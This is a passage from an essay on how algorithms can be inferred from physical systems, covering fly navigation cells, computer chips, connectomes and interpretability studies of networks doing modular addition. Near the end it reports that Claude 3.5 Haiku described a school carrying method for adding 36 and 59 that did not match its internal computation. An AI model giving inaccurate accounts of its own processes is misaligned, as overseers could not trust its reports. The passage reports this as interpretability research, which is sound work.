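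Recordings from nine flies showed that the bump followed their heading while they tracked the edge. The researchers then silenced the compass cells in 12 flies with a protein that blocks the cells' activity in light. During this test, the corridor moved 20 millimetres away each time a fly left it. With the light on, the flies stopped making directed returns and often wandered off upwind. The light did not affect tracking in six control flies, so the light itself probably did not disrupt the returns.

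A different group of cells, called FC2, seems to represent where the fly intends to go. In six flies outside the corridor, the FC2 signal began to point towards the corridor's edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. This timing suggests that the signal isn't just a record of the turn, which is evidence that behaviour alone could not have provided. Silencing these cells also impaired tracking.

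But silencing shows only that the flies need these cells. It removes the signal without replacing it with a different direction, so it is weaker evidence about what the signal represents than rotating the bump. Siliciano and colleagues can partly fill this gap with earlier work by other researchers, who imposed an arbitrary goal on the FC2 cells and found that flies turned to follow it.

### How interventions mislead

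An intervention can put a system into a state that it would never enter by itself. Suppose a technician forces register N in the repeated-addition machine to −1. The machine stops only when N reaches 0, so it will count down from −1 without stopping. The technician might wrongly conclude that N is only an on/off switch.

Electrical stimulation carries a similar risk, because it makes many cells fire together in a way that natural stimuli rarely do. In the experiments on monkeys, a weak current worked partly because it mostly affected cells with the same preference. Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome found in 1993 that much stronger currents made the monkeys' judgements worse without biasing them as consistently, probably because the current spread to cells that preferred other directions. Kim and colleagues' experiment on flies was better protected against this risk. The laser was an unnatural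 input, but the bump outlasted it and then moved normally, so the circuit could evidently sustain that state by itself.

Damaging or silencing one part of a system can also disrupt healthy parts that rely on its signals. In 2015, Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice with a particular interval between presses. Briefly silencing the rats' motor cortex disrupted the skill, yet rats with a permanently destroyed motor cortex could still perform it after recovering from surgery. The motor cortex was therefore not essential for the skill, and suddenly silencing it had probably disturbed other areas that were essential. The same problem can arise in engineered devices, for example when someone removes a transistor from a microprocessor.

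Other parts of a system can also compensate when it loses a part it normally uses. Cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually change their firing while a monkey decides which way a patch of dots is moving, so an observer can often predict the choice from their activity. In 2006, Timothy Hanks and colleagues found that stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. But when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP in 2016, the monkeys' decisions barely changed, although silencing MT made them much worse. One could conclude that an observer can decode the choice from LIP even though the monkey doesn't use LIP to make it.

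Danique Jeurissen and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2022. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and found clear biases in the animals' decisions. The biases faded within a session while the area was still inactive, and weakened from one session to the next, apparently because other areas had taken over. An experimenter who averaged over a long session could easily have missed the effect and concluded that the monkeys never used LIP.

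The remedies for these last two problems conflict. Researchers need to test an animal soon after silencing part of its brain to catch an effect before other areas compensate, but that is also when the sudden loss is most likely to disrupt the remaining areas.

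## What a full physical description leaves open

Several philosophers argue that even knowing the voltage of every wire in a device at every moment might not settle what the device computes, because the physical facts can fit more than one computation. A more practical worry is that someone could have all this data and still not understand it. Two neuroscientists tested this on a 1970s computer chip.

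### One gate, two functions

An OR gate gives a 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, whereas an AND gate needs both. Engineers often build an AND gate so that its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. But a voltage is not a digit, and the same gate fits two descriptions, depending on which voltage means 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
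| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* (2021) that no fact about the gate itself makes one description right and the other wrong. This differs from an ordinary lack of evidence. Shirriff could work out whether a transistor in the 8087's memory meant 1 or 0, but if the gate is all there is, no further measurement will settle whether it computes AND or OR.

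Some circuits compute the same function on either reading. Examples are a NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and a circuit that takes three digits and outputs whichever is in the majority. But such functions are rare. Of the 2³² functions from five binary inputs to one binary output, only 2¹⁶, or one in 65,536, stay the same when 0 and 1 swap places.

Even an adder's function can be ambiguous. Suppose a chain of circuits adds two four-digit binary numbers, and the wire that brings a carry into the right-hand column stays at low voltage. If high voltage means 1, the chain adds correctly. If low voltage means 1, that wire adds an extra 1 every time, so 2 + 3 comes out as 6. In a calculator, the keys and display would settle which function the circuit computes, because they fix which voltages stand for which digits.

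The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a harder case, in which a gate responds differently to low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes OR if we count medium voltages as high, and AND if we count them as low. High means 1 in both cases, so the ambiguity is about which physical differences count as differences between digits.

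### What could settle it?

One proposal is to look at what the gate's voltages represent. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines a gate that connects two touch sensors to a robot arm. We can adapt his example to the gate in the table. Suppose the sensors send a high voltage when they touch something, and a high voltage makes the arm move. The arm then moves only if both sensors touch something, and we would explain this by saying the gate computes AND. Now suppose the sensors send a low voltage when they touch something, and a low voltage makes the arm move. The arm then moves if either sensor touches something, and we would explain this by saying the gate computes OR.

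Shagrir thinks the two machines perform different computations because high voltage represents contact in one and low voltage represents it in the other. On this semantic view, which he also defends in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Egan, who regards content as a gloss on a scientific theory, argues in her *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference between the machines is causal. She thinks it can be fully specified by which voltages the gate receives and how the machine behaves in response, without reference to what the voltages represent.

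Piccinini also considers the gate's causal relations with the parts that supply its inputs and receive its outputs. Shagrir objects that the ambiguity can extend to the whole system. With the three-voltage gate, for example, the arm might move a little for a medium voltage and a lot for a high one, and we would then have to decide whether a little movement counts as movement. Some philosophers therefore look beyond the system to its environment.

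In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) proposes describing the gate without mentioning digits. The gate gives 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and otherwise 0 volts. This description distinguishes it from a gate that gives 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Dewhurst thinks a gate's computation consists only of this pattern, and that whether the gate serves as AND or OR is a separate question about its use.

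Distinguishing computations by their physical differences removes the ambiguity, but it also separates systems that people use in the same way. An adder that distinguishes three voltage ranges and one that distinguishes two would perform different computations, even if people used both for the same sums. Fresco and colleagues note that an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure would not compute the same function either. Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests either relying on experts to say which physical differences matter or accepting the conclusion. Accepting it would mean giving up multiple realisability for computations, which seems a lot to lose to make one gate unambiguous.

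This ambiguity is no reason to prefer behavioural evidence, because someone who can only apply voltages to the gate and observe its output faces it too. Under most of these proposals, an investigator can resolve it by examining more of the system, including its sensors and whatever its output controls. If Shagrir is right, the investigator also needs evidence about what the states represent, which recordings and interventions can help provide.

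### A nerve cell that adds and multiplies

Fresco and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a cell that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. The cell receives one signal about how large the object looks and another about how fast its image is growing. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues asked whether the cell adds or multiplies these signals. Adding could not account for its firing rates, and their experiments suggested that it multiplies using logarithms, as a slide rule does.

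For example, to multiply 100 by 1,000, we can take their logarithms, 2 and 3, add these to get 5, and convert the sum back to 10⁵, or 100,000. In the locust, the branches that receive the two signals compress them, the signals combine where the branches meet, and the part of the cell that starts its spikes roughly reverses the compression. (Only one of the two signals goes through something close to a logarithm, so the match with a slide rule is loose.)

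The place where the branches meet turns inputs of 2 and 3 into an output of 5. This is addition if the inputs stand for 2 and 3, but multiplication if they stand for 100 and 1,000 and the output for 100,000. Fresco and colleagues conclude that this part of the cell computes both functions, and that the parts before and after it use the multiplication. They speculate that brains could save resources by connecting one circuit to different neighbours for different purposes, but offer no evidence that brains do this.

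They accept that someone could raise the same doubt about the neighbours. Researchers may sometimes be able to say what one part computes only if they take as given what the parts around it compute. Still, Gabbiani's group made progress by examining those parts, and could not have done so by studying only the junction or only the locust's jumps.

### Can a stone multiply?

A gate that computes either AND or OR still doesn't compute anything else. Putnam, who helped found the view that mental states are computational states, later argued for the much more radical conclusion that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (1988, quoted in Giunti, 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one affected by its surroundings, such as a stone in the sun. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between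 them.

To see how the argument works, suppose Block's repeated-addition machine multiplies 5 by 3. Register N counts down from 3 to 0, while the answer register, A, goes from 0 to 15. Meanwhile, a stone warms in the sun. Its total physical state is never quite the same twice, so we can match its states with the machine's:

| Time | State of the stone | State of the multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
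| 9:00 | s₁ | N = 3, A = 0 |
| 9:01 | s₂ | N = 2, A = 5 |
| 9:02 | s₃ | N = 1, A = 10 |
| 9:03 | s₄ | N = 0, A = 15 |

The stone now seems to have multiplied 5 by 3. If an automaton returns to an earlier state, we can match that state with a list of the stone's states, such as "s₁ or s₃". Putnam used this argument to attack his own former view that having a mind is only a matter of running the right automaton. If that view were true and every stone ran the right automaton, every stone would have a mind.

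In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same structure as the program.

The best-known reply is by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. If N had started at 2, the multiplier would have stopped with 10 in A. The table doesn't show what the stone would have done in that case, or even which of its states would count as starting with N at 2. If a cloud had covered the sun at 9:01, the stone would have entered a state that isn't in the table.

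Chalmers then shows that this requirement is not strict enough by itself. Even an object with just a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton that takes no input. We could match each dial setting with a different starting state and each tick of the clock with a step of the automaton. The object would then go through the right sequence of states from any starting state.

His solution is to require the parts of a computational state to match separate parts of the physical system. In the multiplier, the state of one physical part stands for N and the state of another stands for A, instead of a single state standing for "N = 2, A = 5". If registers M, N and A each hold eight binary digits, there are 24 digits and 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible combinations. The 24 corresponding physical parts must follow the machine's rules from every one of these combinations, which an ordinary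 stone could do only by an extraordinary coincidence.

In his 2002 reply to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop asked why steps a machine never takes should affect whether it is conscious while it takes the others. This is a serious question for anyone who thinks computation produces consciousness. It matters less for identifying which algorithm a system uses, because a claim about an algorithm is partly a claim about what the system would do with other inputs.

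Searle had anticipated something like Chalmers's reply. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought a deeper problem would remain, because physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. The gate supports his view better than the wall does. Whatever its inputs had been, it would have given the right outputs for both AND and OR, so it passes Chalmers's test for both. Chalmers's reply therefore rules out the claim that everything computes everything, but still leaves a few descriptions to choose between.

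A recording of one run, however detailed, shows only what the system did on that run. To find out whether the system multiplies, investigators need to vary its inputs or internal states, or know enough about its parts to work out what they would have done under other conditions.

### Three games and 3,510 transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience could reveal how a computer chip works. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using registers to store numbers and an arithmetic unit to add and subtract them. A successful method should reveal at least some of this organisation.

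Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, whose voltages they could record and alter at will. They used the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the "behaviours". The simulation was far too slow for anyone to play the games.

One analysis imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time, fixing it in the "on" state, and checking whether the chip could still produce the first picture of each game.

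| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording knew that the chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, though one could easily conclude from this result that it does. The transistors belong to circuits with simple jobs, such as adding digits, and every game uses such circuits. A transistor that mattered to only one game was probably part of a circuit that only that game happened to need while it was starting.

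The other analyses gave results that were just as easy to misread. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, much as some cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli, but the five that Jonas and Kording picked out had no direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, though these were by-products of the computation. A model that treated the transistors as independent was very poor at predicting how many would switch together, even though most pairs were only weakly correlated.

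Some of the results were correct. A method that uses past activity in one region to predict later activity in another correctly showed that the instruction decoder influences the registers. But for Pitfall it did not detect the influence of the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are important, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

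### Is the chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about what the study showed. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Anthony Zador says that the study puts into words what most thoughtful people in the field believe. Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading". He points out that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas "the software is the hardware" in a brain. Brains are also more specialised and variable than chips, and better able to compensate for damage.

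Sejnowski's point about software is a good objection to the experiment that disabled transistors. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which the console reads from a cartridge, so no one should expect to find the differences in the processor. But the objection doesn't account for the misleading rhythms or the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness. Those methods failed on a device that is simpler than a brain and gives the same results every time, and they seem unlikely to be more reliable on a more complex system like the brain.

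The choice of behaviour also made the test harder. Starting a game takes many kinds of instruction, so it involves nearly every part of the chip. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation. If it only added, for instance, the transistors that mattered would include the adder's, and comparing them with the ones that matter for another operation would help to separate the adder from the parts that every instruction uses. They kept to the games because neuroscientists can rarely make a brain do just one thing.

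The study also gives some support to physical methods. Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip only because another team, led by Greg James, had worked out its circuits by examining it. James's team removed the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 overlapping images, and used software and their own judgement to trace the wires and transistors. They could not photograph one layer, so they inferred another 1,018 transistors from the arrangement of the rest. The resulting simulation could run commercial games, which is strong evidence that the circuit description was right.

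One physical method recovered the whole circuit, while the others failed to find its higher-level organisation. This is why Piccinini could use the same chip to answer a sceptic. The successful method had two advantages that are hard to match in a brain: all the transistors work in the same way, and engineers already know how. The circuit description was still only a list of connections. People could recognise registers and an adder in it because they knew from other computers what these look like.

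### From wiring to activity

A similar list exists for a whole nervous system. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a wiring diagram, now usually called a connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They traced the connections among its 302 nerve cells through thousands of electron microscope images. Nearly four decades later, nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from the diagram the way James's team could run games from theirs.

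One reason is that cells, unlike the 6502's transistors, differ in how they respond to their inputs, so the same wiring can perform different computations. Suppose two cells excite each other, and each passes on half the activity it receives, multiplied by a number g that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Each trip around the loop then multiplies the activity by (0.5g)². If g is 1, the activity falls to a quarter each time and soon dies out. If g is 2, it stays constant, so the two cells could serve as a memory. If g is 3, it more than doubles each time.

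Cells can also communicate without being directly connected. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to stimulate the worm's cells one at a time while recording from others, and measured the effects for 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread differently than anatomical models predicted, and some cells responded to others that had no direct connection with them. By studying mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, the team traced part of the discrepancy to these signalling molecules, which cells release into the space around them. The measured effects also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

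This result is evidence against treating a wiring diagram as a full physical description, but not against physical methods, since the researchers found what the diagram lacked by stimulating cells and recording from them.

Work on fruit flies shows that a wiring diagram can predict a great deal when researchers combine it with other information. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network that copied the connections among 64 cell types the fly uses to see movement. They didn't know the cells' electrical properties or the strength of individual connections, so they adjusted these by computer until the network could detect movement in video. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though they had not fitted it to recordings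 from flies.

The method needed both the wiring and the task. Many networks can detect movement, so the task alone would not show what each type of cell does. Many settings of the unknown properties fit the wiring, as the loop of two cells illustrates, but most would not detect movement. The method worked partly because each fly cell connects to relatively few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. It also relied on a good guess about what this part of the brain is for.

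In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 cells of the fly's brain without training a network on any task. They gave every cell the same simple electrical properties and used the main chemical signal each cell releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that take part in feeding. This may have worked because the path from tasting to feeding is fairly direct. A model in which every cell has the same properties would be less likely to succeed where activity circulates for a long time, because small errors would build up.

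Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied that harder case in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They simulated a "teacher" network in place of a real brain, then trained a "student" network with the same connections but unknown cell properties to reproduce the teacher's output. The student could often match that output while its individual cells behaved quite differently from the teacher's. But when they also trained the student to match the activity of a small number of the teacher's cells, it could predict the activity of the rest.

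Their result makes the argument about mimicry more precise, since two networks can share both their behaviour and all their wiring and still work differently inside. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require recording from every cell. The main uncertainty is whether it carries over to animals, because a real brain differs from any model in more ways than the student differed from the teacher.

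### Does the task have to come first?

Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better if they had known that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. Many psychologists and philosophers have similarly argued that researchers must understand what a brain does before they can find out how it does it.

In *What Can the Mind Tell Us About the Brain?*, the philosopher Gary Hatfield argues that psychology must lead the study of mental function because it supplies the descriptions of functions that guide research on the brain. He uses cases from perception and memory to argue that it has also led in practice. The history of research on depth perception fits his claim. In 1838, Charles Wheatstone showed that people see depth when each eye receives a slightly different picture. Physiologists did not find cells in the cat's brain that respond to such differences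 until the 1960s, and without work like Wheatstone's they would have had little reason to test for them.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), the neurologist John Krakauer and colleagues complain that powerful new tools have tempted neuroscientists to study cells without first analysing a task and the behaviour it produces. They recommend starting with that analysis, at least in most cases. Interventions can then test whether particular cells cause the behaviour, but Krakauer and colleagues think understanding comes mainly from the behavioural work.

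Krakauer's own research on Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly, illustrates the approach. In 2007, Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer asked patients to reach for targets at particular speeds. The patients could move fast as accurately as healthy people, but needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. This suggested that the disease affects how much effort the brain puts into a movement. A researcher who knew this would look for different signals in the brain than one who thought the patients couldn't move fast without losing accuracy.

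Hatfield and Krakauer are surely right that a recording means little to someone with no idea what the system does, but that doesn't mean the account of the task has to be complete, or even correct, before anyone looks inside. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. In 2005, Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues showed that cells in a neighbouring area each fire at many places, which form a regular triangular grid across the floor. Studies of how rats find their way had not led anyone to expect such a grid. The researchers did need to know where the rats were, but that assumes very little about the task.

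Evidence from brain damage has also changed how psychologists divide up the mind. In 1953, a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days without remembering that he had done it before. This behavioural evidence, which came from a physical change to his brain, helped persuade psychologists that learning a skill and remembering an event depend on different systems.

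Neither reply is a serious problem for Hatfield, because he accepts that findings about the brain are relevant evidence for psychology. Krakauer and colleagues also allow for interventions, but their case for studying behaviour first is harder to defend when several algorithms fit the behaviour equally well. Experiments on behaviour could not have shown whether a barn owl locates sounds with a row of cells or by comparing two large groups of cells, so researchers waiting for a full behavioural account would have waited indefinitely.

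The philosopher Patricia Churchland suggested in the 1980s that psychology and neuroscience should develop together, each correcting the other. Lappalainen and colleagues' network shows how this can work in detail. They began with a hypothesis about the task and used the wiring to turn it into predictions about dozens of cell types. If they had chosen the wrong task, the network's predictions would probably not have matched the recordings, giving them a reason to revise their account of what that part of the fly's brain does.

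## Artificial neural networks as a test case

The wiring diagrams of worms and flies leave out how individual cells respond to their inputs. An artificial neural network has no such gaps, because everything in it is a number stored in a computer. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, and a common function called ReLU turns any negative total into 0. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which other neurons receive as input. Training sets the weights automatically through many small adjustments, so engineers can produce a network that does a task well without knowing how the network does it.

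Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every value in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value at any point. Nobody can do this with a brain. They say that networks remain hard to understand even with this complete access.

The physics of the processor helps even less. The same network can run on chips from different manufacturers and give nearly the same results. Small differences can arise from rounding when chips add numbers in different orders. Semiconductor theory explains how a chip multiplies, but the chip multiplies in the same way whether the network is translating a sentence or choosing a chess move. A theory of the network's algorithm can therefore leave out the physics of the chip, even though researchers test the theory by reading and altering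 values stored on the chip.

### The chip or the weights?

This description treats the chip as the substrate, but some researchers call the network itself the substrate. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's three levels to language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They put the artificial neurons and their weights at the implementation level and call them the model's physical substrate. They assign the same level to activation patching, a technique that replaces some of a network's activations to see what changes. For the algorithmic level, they mostly recommend behavioural methods from psychology, such as studying a model's errors or asking it how similar two colours are.

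Ayonrinde and Jaburi place both the network's multiplications and the chips that perform them at the level of implementation. They think people already know nearly everything about this level. Listing every multiplication that led to an output always explains it, and even proves that the network gives that output, but the list is too long and detailed to be illuminating. They think mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what networks compute from their internals, is about the algorithmic level.

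The same patching experiment would therefore count as research on implementation for Ku and colleagues, who classify it by what it measures, and as research on algorithms for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who classify it by what it is meant to explain. Their disagreement is mostly about how to classify research, rather than about networks. Ku and colleagues themselves remark that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

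If the substrate is the physical parts and states that carry out the processing, it must be the chip, because a weight is a number that the chip stores as a pattern of electrical charge. The network's layers and connections are closer to what Piccinini calls architecture, which many technologies could provide. Reading an activation is still a physical method, because the software copies a state of the chip's memory. Inferring a number from the charges requires a linking assumption that is about as safe as such assumptions get. Inferring what the number stands for requires another assumption, and here researchers who study networks face much the same problem as neuroscientists.

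### Addition on a circle

Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks have a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. For a few years, the standard example of an algorithm recovered from a network's internals came from networks that do this kind of addition.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113. The main network saw 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums in training. It was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers have a step called attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, followed by a layer of artificial neurons.

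The algorithm they found is easier to follow with a modulus of 5. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and describe each by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, which gives (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288 degrees, which gives (0.309, −0.951). To add 3 and 4, the network needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Two identities from school trigonometry supply them, with A as the first angle and B as the second:

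- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588

The point (−0.809, 0.588) is at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
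| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring numbers would be only about 3 degrees apart, and an answer that was wrong by 1 would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined avoided this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. Different wrong answers score high on different circles. On the 14-place circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. On the 35-place circle, the same answer scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores high on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

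Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the weights and activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They then found that the cosines and sines of the sum on each circle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activity. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to the circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

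The network's internals also showed that it learned to add gradually, although its answers improved suddenly. It soon got its training sums right but did badly on other sums until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it improved sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular algorithm had been forming while the network still relied on memorised sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive measures of such progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The measures would therefore have been little use to someone who wanted to predict the improvement but did not yet know the algorithm.

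### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two networks that added modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, and they concluded that it used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. They made the second network's attention step always give the two numbers equal weight. Both networks got every sum right, but Zhong and colleagues thought the second used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

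The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. With a modulus of 5, three pairs of numbers add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Its distance from the centre | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.809 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |

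The directions 72° and 252° are opposite, so all three points lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to identify which line the halfway point is on or near. The name "Pizza" comes from the slices around each line, on either side of the centre. Identifying the slice requires only absolute values, which a layer of ReLU neurons can easily compute, whereas the Clock has to multiply one input by the other.

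The Pizza method is less reliable when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited the Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The Clock network got all of them right with three circles.

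They had two main reasons for thinking that the networks used different algorithms. First, the score for the right answer in the Pizza network depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as in the last column of the table. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock's formula. Second, small changes to a number's internal coordinates affected the Pizza network's scores in almost the same way whichever of the two numbers was changed, which was not true of the Clock network.

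The first kind of evidence comes from output scores, so someone could have collected part of it without looking at the network's internals. But the mimicry would have been perfect to someone who saw only the answers.

There were other possibilities too. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers on clear circles. In some of the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out what algorithms those networks used.

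### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) challenges the claim that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. It argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use this way, but a group of neurons can respond to numbers that are roughly evenly spaced. In one group in the Pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Several groups with different spacings together identify the answer, and the Clock network has such groups too.

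*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, along with hundreds of new ones. If attention had already multiplied the inputs, as the Clock requires, the sums should lie on a circle when they reach the neurons. In both published networks, they were instead spread over a disc, as the Pizza predicts. The paper concludes that both designs learn the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

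Part of this dispute is about how different two procedures must be to count as different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that received the two numbers side by side, and in these networks the sums formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They count this as the same algorithm because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. Someone could accept all their measurements and still say the networks use two different algorithms. Similarly, someone could accept that two networks share an abstract plan and still care that their output scores differ. But whether the Clock network multiplies its inputs before they reach the neurons is a factual question, and the newer evidence counts against the 2023 account. Testing more sums would not have helped answer it, since all the networks get them right.

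Later work has given more support to the circles. In networks without attention, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how neurons that each use a single frequency combine to give the right answer, and traces the choice of frequencies to the network's random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern for a more general form of modular addition. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model trained to turn images of two numbers into an image of their sum formed the products of sines and cosines that appear in the trigonometric identities.

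### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in such models often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neuron layers, made of units called features that are easier to interpret. They then traced how features influenced other features, from the question to the answer.

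"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses at the same time to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that favours answers ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. They had found no such procedure inside it. They suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned separately how to do it. Citing several other studies, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that language models don't reliably describe the processes behind their own outputs.

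A model's description of its method is behavioural evidence, and here it pointed to the wrong algorithm. Response times would not have helped much either, although Pylyshyn considered them a main source of evidence about algorithms. A standard transformer goes through the same layers for each piece of text it produces, so it takes about as long to add 36 and 59 as to add 2 and 2. Errors would be more useful, because if the two paths can fail separately, a bad estimate of the sum's size should sometimes produce an answer that is wrong by exactly 10.

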